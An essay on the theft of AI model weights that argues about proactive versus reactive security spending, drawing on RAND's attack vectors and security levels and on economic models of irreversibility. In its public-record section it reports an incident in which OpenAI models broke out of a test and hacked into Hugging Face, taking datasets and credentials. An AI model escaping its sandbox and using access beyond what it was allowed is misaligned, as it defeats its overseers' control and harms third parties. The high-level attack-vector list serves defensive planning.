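# Learning from breaches when stolen AI model weights cannot be recovered

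## Model weights, theft and learning from breaches

Many organisations strengthen their computer security only after a breach, when they spend money on the weaknesses that the attack exposed. This works as long as the organisation still has something to protect afterwards. A developer of artificial intelligence may not, because someone who copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model can keep it for good. It is therefore unclear whether AI developers can rely on learning from their own breaches, since the first serious one may cause a loss they cannot reverse.

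### What a thief gets

A large language model turns text into more text through a very long series of arithmetic operations. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those operations, called the model weights, until the output is useful. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, applies the term to every parameter a model learns in training. Nearly all the cost of a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The stakes of theft are highest for frontier models, which are at or near the most capable level of their time.

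Weights are ordinary data, so a copy is identical to the original and a model that runs on the copy has the same abilities. Copying leaves the original in place, and the developer's own service carries on as before. Moving data out of an organisation without permission is called exfiltration. RAND put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes, and judged that this makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot or block.

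The thief then has to run the model, which according to RAND requires computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. A model of several terabytes also needs many specialised processors working together, and software to divide the work among them. Meta supplies code for running its Llama models, but someone who stole a closed model would have to steal the code too, or write it.

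Skilled staff also matter, especially for removing the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that many people lack the skill or motive to do this even with models that anyone may download, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. A state, a rival company or a well-funded criminal group could probably meet all these needs. An amateur might be unable to run the stolen model but could still post the weights for others.

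### How weights differ from other stolen things

Stolen customer data cannot be recovered either, so irreversibility alone does not set model weights apart. In the autumn of 2026, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, Uber began notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The data had leaked through Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Those drivers cannot change their dates of birth, but Uber still holds records on them and will hold records on every driver who joins later, and better security protects those records from future theft.

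Stolen access is less serious than stolen weights because the owner can end it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. The service that resold this access has since announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys. A developer can't cut off stolen weights this way, because they run on the thief's own machines.

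Like model weights, source code and research ideas can be worth a great deal to a rival. Ideas are also hard to guard. RAND observes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and that many more employees need to know the architecture than need to read the weights. The intruder who got into OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 gained this kind of knowledge. A rival with only the ideas or the code must still find the data and pay for the training run, both of which a rival with the weights can skip.

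Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The difference between distillation and weight theft matters when reading news stories about "stolen" models, because a developer can detect and block the accounts used for distillation, and the firm behind them gets an imitation rather than the model itself.

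### Learning from a breach, step by step

Breach-driven learning means that an organisation raises or redirects its security spending in response to a breach it has itself suffered. It has four steps: the loss, its discovery, the diagnosis of how it happened, and reform. The resulting spending is reactive, unlike proactive spending, which comes before any loss.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026 and hired investigators from Palo Alto Networks. The investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group that was after money and had taken billing details and "secrets", the digital credentials that let people and programs into a system. The attackers had used Fireworks' internal credentials to enter customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup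 Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Fireworks began revoking the compromised credentials and hardening its systems.

On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. A company learns most about the route the thief took, and eighteen days is a short time to close the others. According to Ink's account, Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened. Elsewhere the dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and discovery, can be far longer, and the other two steps cannot begin until the intrusion is discovered.

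All this rests on the usually unstated assumption that there is still something to protect. Fireworks still has more than 10,000 customers, and their data is as worth protecting as it was in September. Its breach is therefore a repeated loss, meaning one that leaves the asset worth protecting, and reform can prevent the next breach. After a one-time loss, protecting the same asset no longer achieves anything.

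RAND excludes from its study open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for download, because there is no value in securing particular copies once anyone can have the file. A thief who posts stolen weights online puts the developer in the same position. If the thief keeps them private, the developer can still deny the model to a second thief. The developer will also very likely have a newer model in training, which security reforms can protect. Theft is therefore a one-time loss for a particular model, and strictly so only once its weights are widely available. How much protecting the next model helps depends on how long the stolen one stays dangerous or valuable.

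A defender who delays spending until events show whether and where it is needed saves the cost of guarding against attacks that never come. This saving is the value of waiting. When losses repeat, a defender who waits suffers one bad episode and can then aim its defences better, but after a one-time loss it may have learned a great deal about how to protect something that it no longer has to itself.

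### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Any reform, before or after a theft, needs some picture of what it is meant to stop. RAND's 2024 report gives the most detailed public one. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways in which an attacker could get closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories:

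- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps or the signals that equipment gives off
- physical entry, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover
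- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 attack vectors against real systems. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged eight vectors infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A developer that has only fought off criminals could therefore have no experience of those eight.

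Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software defences do not stop an employee who takes a bribe. RAND therefore describes whole packages of measures, the security levels SL1 to SL5, ordered by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try many targets at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication |
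| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
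| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The packages for SL2 and above include red-team exercises, which are authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. At SL4, a red team tries to steal the weights.

RAND claimed only that a system at SL5, its highest security level, could plausibly stop most operations by the strongest states. It judged that nobody could build one in 2024 and suggested that the missing measures might take around five years to develop. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are best read as informed judgements about what should work, and no developer has been able to test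 SL5 in practice. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still thought AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND had stated that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND was referring to Meta's Llama, which leaked in 2023 after Meta had shared it with selected researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible if theft means an intruder or insider taking weights that the developer was keeping to itself.

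For the following year, news searches up to December 2026 found no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed weights. The searches did not cover criminal cases, so they do not rule one out.

The Fireworks breaches may have exposed model weights. Greig lists "datasets and other AI-related data" among what the second intruders reached, and UNN, relaying Bloomberg, mentions partly built AI models in connection with the first breach. Инк reports that Fireworks itself named model weights among the compromised data. None of the three identifies the models, but Fireworks' business is running open models for its customers, so the most likely candidates are versions that customers had adapted for their own use. If Инк is right, it is no longer safe to say that nobody has ever confirmed a theft of weights, though the narrower statement about frontier developers still holds.

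Another intrusion, in July 2026, drew more attention. OpenAI's own models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* reports that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and mentions no stolen weights. For model weights, this was at most a near miss, an event that could have caused a serious loss but did not.

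The lack of publicly known thefts does not show that none occurred. A theft enters the public record only if the developer notices it, decides or is obliged to disclose it, and gives enough detail for others to confirm it. RAND reports that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting the known cases will therefore understate how often such attacks happen.

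The absence of known cases is some evidence about whether weights have been stolen, but it is stronger evidence about criminals than about intelligence agencies. A criminal who stole frontier weights would probably want to sell them, demand a ransom or show off, and any of these would tend to attract notice. The lack of such cases is therefore fair evidence that criminal thefts are rare or have not happened. An intelligence agency would have every reason to use its copy secretly, so outsiders might be unable to distinguish a successful theft from no attempt at all.

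People who work on AI security take the second possibility seriously. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve the field. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. This is evidence of what specialists fear rather than of what has happened. It is not fully independent of RAND's evidence, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both papers. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, an interest the paper discloses.

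## The case for spending after a breach

Nobody can say in advance which attacks an organisation will face, and money spent guarding against the wrong ones does no good. The economists and computer scientists who defend reactive spending start from this point. Eric Johnson, a management scholar who disagrees with them, summarises their view fairly in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* In his summary, prevention needs large sums at the start and the threats keep changing, so it is cheaper to watch what attackers do and then spend on defences against those attacks.

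### Waiting as an option

In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn gave this view an economic basis in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options*, which recommended a "wait-and-see" approach. In finance, an option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and people pay for that right even though they may never use it. A firm that can put off an investment has a similar right, which economists call a real option. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2007), Gordon told a US congressional committee that delaying security spending is a "deferment option" of this kind.

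Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security control costs $1 million and there is an even chance that the threat it stops is real. If the threat is real, the control would prevent $3 million of losses over its life, including $500,000 in the first year. A firm that buys the control immediately can expect to gain $500,000, which is $1.5 million in expected savings minus the $1 million cost.

If the firm instead waits a year and buys only if the attack comes, it has an even chance of gaining $1.5 million (the remaining $2.5 million of losses, minus the cost) and an even chance of spending nothing. Its expected gain is $750,000, so waiting is better even though the control was worth buying at the start. The firm avoids a useless $1 million purchase half the time but loses $500,000 the other half. Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the expected loss during the wait exceeds the expected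 saving.

Gordon argued that this reasoning suits security because the benefits of security are unusually hard to estimate. They consist of losses that do not happen, so the better the security, the fewer losses a firm will observe. Firms also rarely have data on the most important losses, which come from departing customers and legal liability. A breach provides some of the missing information. Gordon still told the committee that the difficulty of estimating risks was no excuse for not trying.

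Firms seem to behave as the theory recommends. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) draws partly on case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, all of which had suffered major breaches. After a significant breach, firms immediately increased their security spending by a lot. Earnings often fell in the year of the breach, but the long-term financial damage was usually insignificant. A survey of executives also found that firms with a recent major breach devoted a different share of their computing budget to security than other firms did. Finance chiefs were less confident than the heads of computing and security that anyone could anticipate breaches or estimate their cost, which may help explain why those who control the money prefer to wait.

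This is good evidence that reactive spending is common, but weaker evidence that it is wise, because a firm that had simply neglected its security would also spend heavily after a breach. The finding about long-term damage supports the case better, because it suggests that these companies could withstand a breach and learn from it.

### The iterated weakest link

Real attackers choose where to strike, but the example above treats an attack as a matter of chance. Böhme and Moore (2010) include the attacker's choice in their iterated weakest link model. A system's weakest link is the part that is cheapest to attack. Each time the defender fixes the weakest link, the attacker moves to the next cheapest part.

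Their example is the fraud that followed a change in British payment cards. Banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, and fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But they had not foreseen how quickly criminals would start using cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, or how far fraud would rise on purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began to issue devices that checked PINs for online payments. They could have tried to close every route at the start, but they would have had to guess which ones criminals would find worth using.

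In the model, the defender owns an asset worth $1 million, which earns 5%, or $50,000, in each round. The asset faces 25 threats, and the defender knows the price of a defence against each one. The defender decides which defences to buy. The attacker then uses the cheapest threat still open, but only if the attack is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset's value.

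The attacker knows the true cost of every attack. The defender has only estimates, which start at $15,000 for the cheapest attack and rise by $1,000 from each threat to the next. Böhme and Moore use σ (sigma) for the defender's uncertainty, meaning how far the true costs stray from these estimates. At σ = 0 the estimates are exact, and if the attacker gains what the defender loses, eleven of the threats cost no more than the $25,000 they would bring in. The defender does best to buy eleven defences, because blocking those threats leaves nothing worth attacking.

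Böhme and Moore then compare a defender who must choose once and for all with one who can add defences after seeing an attack:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Single choice: defences bought | Single choice: rounds with an attack | Adaptive: defences bought at the start | Adaptive: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
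| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 4, the defender that can choose only once does best to buy no defences. Its ranking of the threats is so unreliable that a moderate number of defences would probably leave a cheap attack open, and blocking all 25 threats would cost more than the attacks do. It is therefore attacked every round and earns 2.5% of the asset per round, the 5% return minus the 2.5% loss. The adaptive defender starts with seven defences, then blocks other threats after the attacker uses them, and earns 3.0%.

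Learning from attacks raises the defender's return by half a percentage point, which is more than half of what uncertainty takes away. Judging by the returns on security spending that Böhme and Moore report, eleven defences cost about $16,500 a round, so a defender with perfect knowledge would earn roughly 3.35%, compared with 2.5% for the single-choice defender.

The results at σ = 1 are less dramatic and perhaps closer to an ordinary company's position. The adaptive defender buys three fewer defences at the start than the defender who chooses once, and suffers more attacks. But its return on security spending (the losses avoided minus the spending, as a share of the spending) is higher, at 52.8% compared with 31.2%. Böhme and Moore conclude that breaches can be "unavoidable side-effects of smart defense strategies", so a breach does not by itself show that the victim was careless.

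Even at σ = 8, the model's adaptive defender buys three defences in advance, and at σ = 4 the first seven are worth buying only because the defender can react later. The strongest case for reactive spending is therefore a case for a modest initial defence and a reserve. An AI developer may have little idea which of the attack vectors RAND listed would be the cheapest way into its own systems, but it could reasonably cover the most likely ones and keep some money back.

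Böhme and Moore note that their model finds the best policy for the defender but leaves out the costs that a breach imposes on other people. Where those costs are large, they say, public policy may have to make up for spending that was sensible for the firm but too low for everyone else.

### A reactive defender who learns

Böhme and Moore's figures depend on particular assumptions about costs and losses. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a more general result. A defender that learns of its weaknesses only when someone attacks them can, over enough rounds, do almost as well as the best fixed proactive defence. This holds for any sequence of attacks, including irrational ones, and even if the attacker always knows how the defender has divided its budget.

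Barth and colleagues represent an organisation as a map of states joined by steps. A state might be "the attacker controls the public web server", and a step might lead from there to the customer database. Some states carry a reward for the attacker. An attack is a path through the map from a fixed starting point, and the attacker receives the sum of the rewards along the way.

The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the steps. Money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use but never blocks it completely. The same spending adds less to the attacker's cost when the step has a larger attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling up a corridor with bricks, where a wider corridor takes more bricks to reach a given height. Each step costs the attacker the money spent defending it divided by its attack surface,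 and the cost of an attack is the sum of these costs along its path.

They measure success by the attacker's return on attack:

return on attack = total reward ÷ total cost to the attacker

If an attack path costs the attacker 4 units and yields 8, the return on attack is 2. Doubling the defences along that path cuts the return to 1. The defender aims to push the return so low that the attacker goes elsewhere or gives up.

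The game repeats the same sequence many times:

1. The defender divides its budget among the steps.
2. The attacker, knowing the division, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which steps the attacker used and how hard each is to defend.
4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the reward.

The reactive defender gives a weight to every step that attackers have used and divides the budget among those steps in proportion to their weights. Steps that attackers have never used get nothing. Each time an attacker uses a step, the defender multiplies its weight by a factor greater than one, and the factor is larger for steps that are easier to defend. Suppose the factor is 1.25 for two steps that are equally easy to defend, and attackers have used one of them three times and the other once. The weights are then about 1.95 and 1.25, so the first step gets 61% of the budget and the second 39%.

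With a very large factor, the defender would spend its whole budget on the latest attack and leave everything else undefended, which is the mistake critics of reactive security usually have in mind. A factor close to one would produce almost no response. Barth and colleagues choose a factor that shrinks each round, so each new attack moves less of the budget than the one before.

With this rule, they show, the attacker's overall return on attack is at most slightly higher than it would have been against the best fixed defence. "Slightly" can mean any margin one likes, provided the game lasts long enough. A companion result for the attacker's average profit per round gives a better idea of how long that is. The attacker's extra profit against the reactive defender, compared with the best fixed defence, is no more than

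B × √(ln N ÷ 2T) + B × (ln N + m) ÷ T

where B is the defence budget, N the number of steps, T the number of rounds, and m the average of one divided by the attack surface. With 25 steps that each have an attack surface of one, the limit is 82% of the budget after 10 attacks, 17% after 100 and 4% after 1,000. These are worst cases, and a real defender might learn much faster. Still, the guarantee says little about a defender who has suffered only a few attacks.

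The defender in the comparison is hard to match in some respects because it knows the whole map from the start, but it must stick to one division of the budget. Barth and colleagues say the result stays much the same if this defender can revise its plan a fixed number of times. They do not claim that reactive defence is always better, and they give an example in which the best fixed defence slightly outperforms every possible reactive one.

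A proactive defender with ordinary human knowledge can do far worse than a reactive one. If only one of 25 equally difficult targets contains anything the attacker wants, a defender who does not know which one must spread its budget evenly. The attacker's return is then 25 times what it would be if the whole budget protected the right target. A reactive defender finds that target by watching where the attacker goes. A reactive defender can also do better than a well-informed proactive one when the attacker is ignorant. For example, a proactive software company might find five equally serious flaws and divide its effort equally among them, although attackers have discovered only one.

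### The conditions these results need

All three arguments depend on features of the situation that hold for some assets and not for others. Together they amount to four conditions:

- **No single attack is catastrophic.** The defender survives each loss with something still worth protecting.
- **The defender observes the attacks.** It learns that an attack has happened and which route the attacker took.
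- **The game repeats.** There are enough later rounds for the lesson to pay for itself.
- **The budget can move cheaply.** The defender can shift money and staff to the weakness it has just discovered, and soon enough to matter.

Barth and colleagues state the conditions about catastrophe and the budget. Their example of a tolerable loss is the theft of credit card numbers, which is regrettable but does not end the business. They concede that reactive security is poorly suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Böhme and Moore assume a similar limit in their numbers. The defender never loses more than 2.5% of the asset in a round, and the asset is worth as much in the next round as in the last.

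The need to observe attacks is easy to overlook because the models assume that the defender can see them. In Barth and colleagues' game, the defender sees the attacker's whole path after every attack, however stealthy. They suggest that organisations use monitoring tools and study the logs after an intrusion, but an organisation has to buy those tools before the first attack. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that invest in incident response only when incidents become frequent, severe or expensive enough. These organisations built up their capability too late and fell into a loop that left management unaware of the risks. This could happen because an organisation that notices few incidents has little reason to spend more on noticing them.

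Learning from a breach can make up for the loss only if breaches recur. In the wait-and-see example, the firm recovers its first-year loss by spending better over the remaining life of the control. If the control would be useful for only one more year, the firm might not recover the loss. The breaches need not be disasters, because small intrusions also reveal routes that attackers can use. But an intrusion reveals only the routes its attacker used, so intrusions by criminals may teach a developer little about how states would attack.

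How cheaply a defender can shift its spending depends on the defence. Barth and colleagues imagine a manager reassigning staff from firewalls to database access, which might take days. Spending on buildings, hardware or a redesigned network is harder to shift. Böhme and Moore found that, at moderate uncertainty, sunk costs (money a defender cannot recover once spent) led the adaptive defender to buy more protection in advance. Long delays are a separate problem, and a serious one for AI developers. A developer that began work on the measures still missing from SL5 only after an attack would probably remain exposed for years, however much money it had.

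Reactive spending can still be a reasonable policy for much of an AI company. Barth and colleagues recommend it for the parts of an organisation where losses are survivable and the budget can be adjusted. An AI developer has many such parts, including customer records, billing systems and cloud accounts. Learning from small losses there could also leave the developer more money to protect the assets whose loss it could not survive.

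### Evidence from American healthcare

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) is the main empirical test of these ideas. It compared American healthcare organisations' proactive and reactive security purchases with their later security failures. The sample covered 2,386 organisations and used industry survey data from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

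Kwon and Johnson analysed the data with a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how different factors raise or lower the rate of an event over time. The model produces a hazard ratio for each factor, where 1 means no effect and less than 1 means fewer failures. In one version of the analysis, they measured investment by the estimated price of six kinds of product: antivirus software, encryption, firewalls, intrusion detection, spam filters and user authentication. Each additional unit of proactive investment had a hazard ratio of 0.960, or about 4% fewer failures, which was statistically significant. The ratio for reactive investment was 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

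Temple University adds that proactive investment was associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying the people affected. Johnson concluded that proactive spending was more cost-effective as well as more protective. The cost finding does more damage to the case for waiting, because Böhme and Moore's model already predicts that a defender who waits will suffer more breaches. They also expect that defender to get better value for money, which the healthcare organisations apparently did not.

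There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Only an organisation that has already had a breach can make a reactive investment, so the reactive group contains organisations that were already weak or attractive to attackers. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for self-selection, but the correction may not have removed the whole problem. The difference between the estimated effects of the two kinds of spending is also uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the estimates differ by about 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than researchers usually require before calling a difference significant.

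Another version of the model compares proactive investment more directly with the rest and gives a hazard ratio of 0.056, or a failure rate about 94% lower. The result is statistically strong, but it is hard to believe that buying ordinary security products earlier could have so large an effect. The organisations that had avoided breaches probably differed in other ways too.

The study also compares types of purchase, whereas the models compare whole strategies. Böhme and Moore's adaptive defender buys some protection in advance and adds more after an attack, so its purchases would fall into both of Kwon and Johnson's categories. Waiting is most valuable to a defender who doesn't know what to buy, but the six product types in the study were standard by 2005, so a hospital had little need of a breach to learn that it should have a firewall, for example.

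The study does give reason to doubt that organisations learn well from the breaches they suffer. Barth and colleagues' defender considers all past attacks and adjusts by a carefully chosen amount, but a hospital under pressure after a breach might buy whatever looks reassuring. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied American hospitals, argue that some organisations adopt security practices more for show than for use, and that this affects how much they benefit. Kwon and Johnson's results for legal pressure fit this explanation. Where the law pushed organisations to act, more than three-quarters of the benefit of additional proactive investment disappeared, perhaps because the organisations were trying to satisfy the rules instead of analysing their own threats.

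Johnson explains the advantage of proactive spending by arguing that it also involves learning. An organisation that looks for its weaknesses before an attack finds out which failures are most likely and can spend accordingly. But in Barth and colleagues' model, the reactive defender discovers a weakness only when someone exploits it, and in Böhme and Moore's model, the defender can improve its estimates only by being attacked. If an organisation can get much of the same information by testing its own systems, it has less to gain from waiting for an attack.

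## The case for spending before a theft

Barth and colleagues exclude catastrophic attacks from their case for reactive security. People who want AI developers to secure their weights early argue that a single theft is such an attack, because the developer permanently loses sole control of the model.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has left the developer's control.
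2. One copy carries most of the model's strategic value, meaning what the model is worth to a rival, a state or a criminal.
3. Security reform after a theft protects nothing that the thief already has.
4. A developer that waits for a theft therefore learns its lesson too late to use it, and the value of waiting disappears.

Few people dispute that stolen weights cannot be recovered once they are public. If a single known thief has the file, a court or government might conceivably force the thief to delete it, but the developer couldn't be sure that no other copy existed.

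The claim about strategic value is more open to dispute. In its favour, RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report, argued in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), that whatever a thief still needs is minor compared with the computing power, data and algorithms used to make the weights.

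However, rivals have found other ways to get similar abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes speculation that Chinese developers used distillation to build models almost as capable as the American ones, faster and far more cheaply. Developers cannot stop this entirely by blocking accounts, because firms also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Strong open-weight models are also available. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot admits that its Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but claims it beats some of them at certain tasks. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good as the stolen one, a thief gains only the difference in ability. That difference could still matter a great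 deal to someone who wants a dangerous ability that only the best model has.

It is true almost by definition that reform cannot protect what a thief already has, though it can still protect the developer's next model.

The conclusion that a developer learns too late by waiting applies only if it waits for its own weights to be stolen, since a warning from elsewhere may come in time. It also doesn't follow that the developer should spend now, because the theft might cost less than preventing it.

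### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer has a model to protect for 20 periods, and there is a 50% chance that a capable thief is targeting it. If so, each period without protection carries a 20% chance of a successful theft. A fully effective defence costs 1 per period, and the developer notices every theft.

Suppose first that the losses repeat, so that each breach costs 10 and leaves the asset worth protecting. The developer has three policies to choose from:

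- **Defend from the start.** This costs 20 × 1 = 20.
- **Never defend.** The expected cost is 0.5 × 20 × 0.2 × 10 = 20.
- **Wait for the first breach, then defend.** If there is no thief, this costs nothing. If there is one, the chance of at least one breach in 20 periods is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%, so the first breach costs 9.9 on average. It usually comes early and leaves an average of 15.1 periods to defend, which cost another 15.1. The total is 25, and halving it for the chance that there is no thief gives about 12.5.

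Waiting is the cheapest policy by 7.5 because the developer pays for a defence only if the thief turns out to exist.

If the first theft takes everything, nothing is left to defend afterwards, so waiting for a breach becomes the same policy as never defending. Both cost 0.5 × 0.988 × the loss. If the loss is about 40.5, never defending costs 20, as before, but waiting now costs 20 too, so it no longer has an advantage. If the loss is 200, both cost about 99.

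| | Defend from the start | Never defend | Wait for the first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated losses of 10 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| One-time loss of 40.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One-time loss of 200 | 20 | 99 | 99 |

A one-time loss does not always justify a defence. If the theft took everything but everything was worth only 10, leaving the model undefended would cost about 5 and defending it would cost 20. But the developer can't wait for proof of a thief before spending anything and then protect what remains, so it has to decide based on what it knows before the theft.

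The size of the loss also matters. Even when losses repeat, waiting is no longer the cheapest policy once each breach costs more than about 25, because the first breach then outweighs the saving from waiting. With a one-time loss of 200, delaying defence by just one period raises the expected cost from 20 to about 37. The developer runs a 10% risk of losing 200, which costs 20 on average, and has a 90% chance of paying for the remaining 19 periods of defence, which adds about 17.

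### Decisions that cannot be undone

Economists worked out the general theory of such decisions for land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that an efficient policy will generally restrict activities with uncertain environmental costs to some extent. In the same year, Claude Henry described what economists now call the irreversibility effect, which is that someone who expects to know more before making later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people behave this way, and their data strongly supported Henry's result.

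Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dam would be worth 60 to a community if it were built now and 50 if it were built next year. By next year the community will know whether the untouched valley is worth 100 or nothing, which are equally likely. Someone who ignores this information will value the valley at 50, the average, and build the dam now because it is worth 60. But if the community waits, it can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. The difference of 25 between this and the valley's average value is its quasi-option value, which is what the community gains by being able to act on what it learns.

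Gordon used much the same reasoning to defend delaying security spending, but he treated the spending as the irreversible step. For model weights, the irreversible step may be leaving them unprotected. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines this kind of problem, in which the harm comes from failing to act, using the example of a polluted lake. If a government controls the pollution and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the trout die out, another species may take their place, and cleaning the water will not bring the trout back.

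Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if a decision-maker who does not act during it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile. Information that arrives after a critical period has no economic value because it cannot change any decision. Taking the prospect of learning into account strengthens the case for acting during that period.

An AI developer's critical period is the last one in which it can put a defence in place before the theft. The developer cannot know when that period will be, and it may come years before the theft because the strongest defences take so long to build. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, sufficient security would require investments "starting today".

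Fisher and Hanemann also identify cases in which the argument is weaker. If doing nothing produces the information, there is more reason to do nothing. Learning from breaches works this way, but the information from a complete theft comes too late to protect the stolen weights, so the developer can use it only for other assets. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag, as when a developer catches an intruder before the weights have been taken, the prospect of learning could count for or against acting at once.

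Their results for temporary damage support early action more strongly. Suppose failing to act does damage that nobody can repair for one period, after which the system starts completely afresh. The prospect of learning then still strengthens the case for acting at the beginning. A sequence of AI models might fit this description if the theft of one did no harm to the next.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that a delay gains nothing if it will not resolve the ignorance. Waiting for a theft may not resolve it, because the theft might go unnoticed.

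### Security spending is partly irreversible too

A developer that builds an isolated data centre cannot get its money back if it later finds that no serious thief was interested. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that such sunk costs favour waiting, while irreversible damage favours acting sooner. A power company that installs filters now gives up the chance to learn first whether it needs them, but delay allows some permanent damage. A cost-benefit analysis that ignores both effects makes two opposite errors, which may not cancel out.

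Pindyck describes the economist Charles Kolstad's result that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if the pollution is permanent and the policy to reduce it has no sunk costs. If some of the policy's costs are sunk, uncertainty could be a reason to pollute either less or more at the start.

In one version of Pindyck's own model, society can pay a sunk cost to end emissions of a pollutant whose harmfulness changes unpredictably over time. An ordinary analysis would recommend acting when the expected harm from further emissions equals the cost of stopping them. Uncertainty multiplies this threshold by γ ÷ (γ − 1), where γ (gamma) is a number greater than one that falls as the uncertainty rises. If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ satisfies

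γ × (γ − 1) = 2 × discount rate ÷ volatility²

If, for illustration, the discount rate is 4% and annual volatility is 20%, the right-hand side equals 2, and so does γ. The threshold is then twice the harm that an ordinary analysis would require, and society should wait until the harm reaches it.

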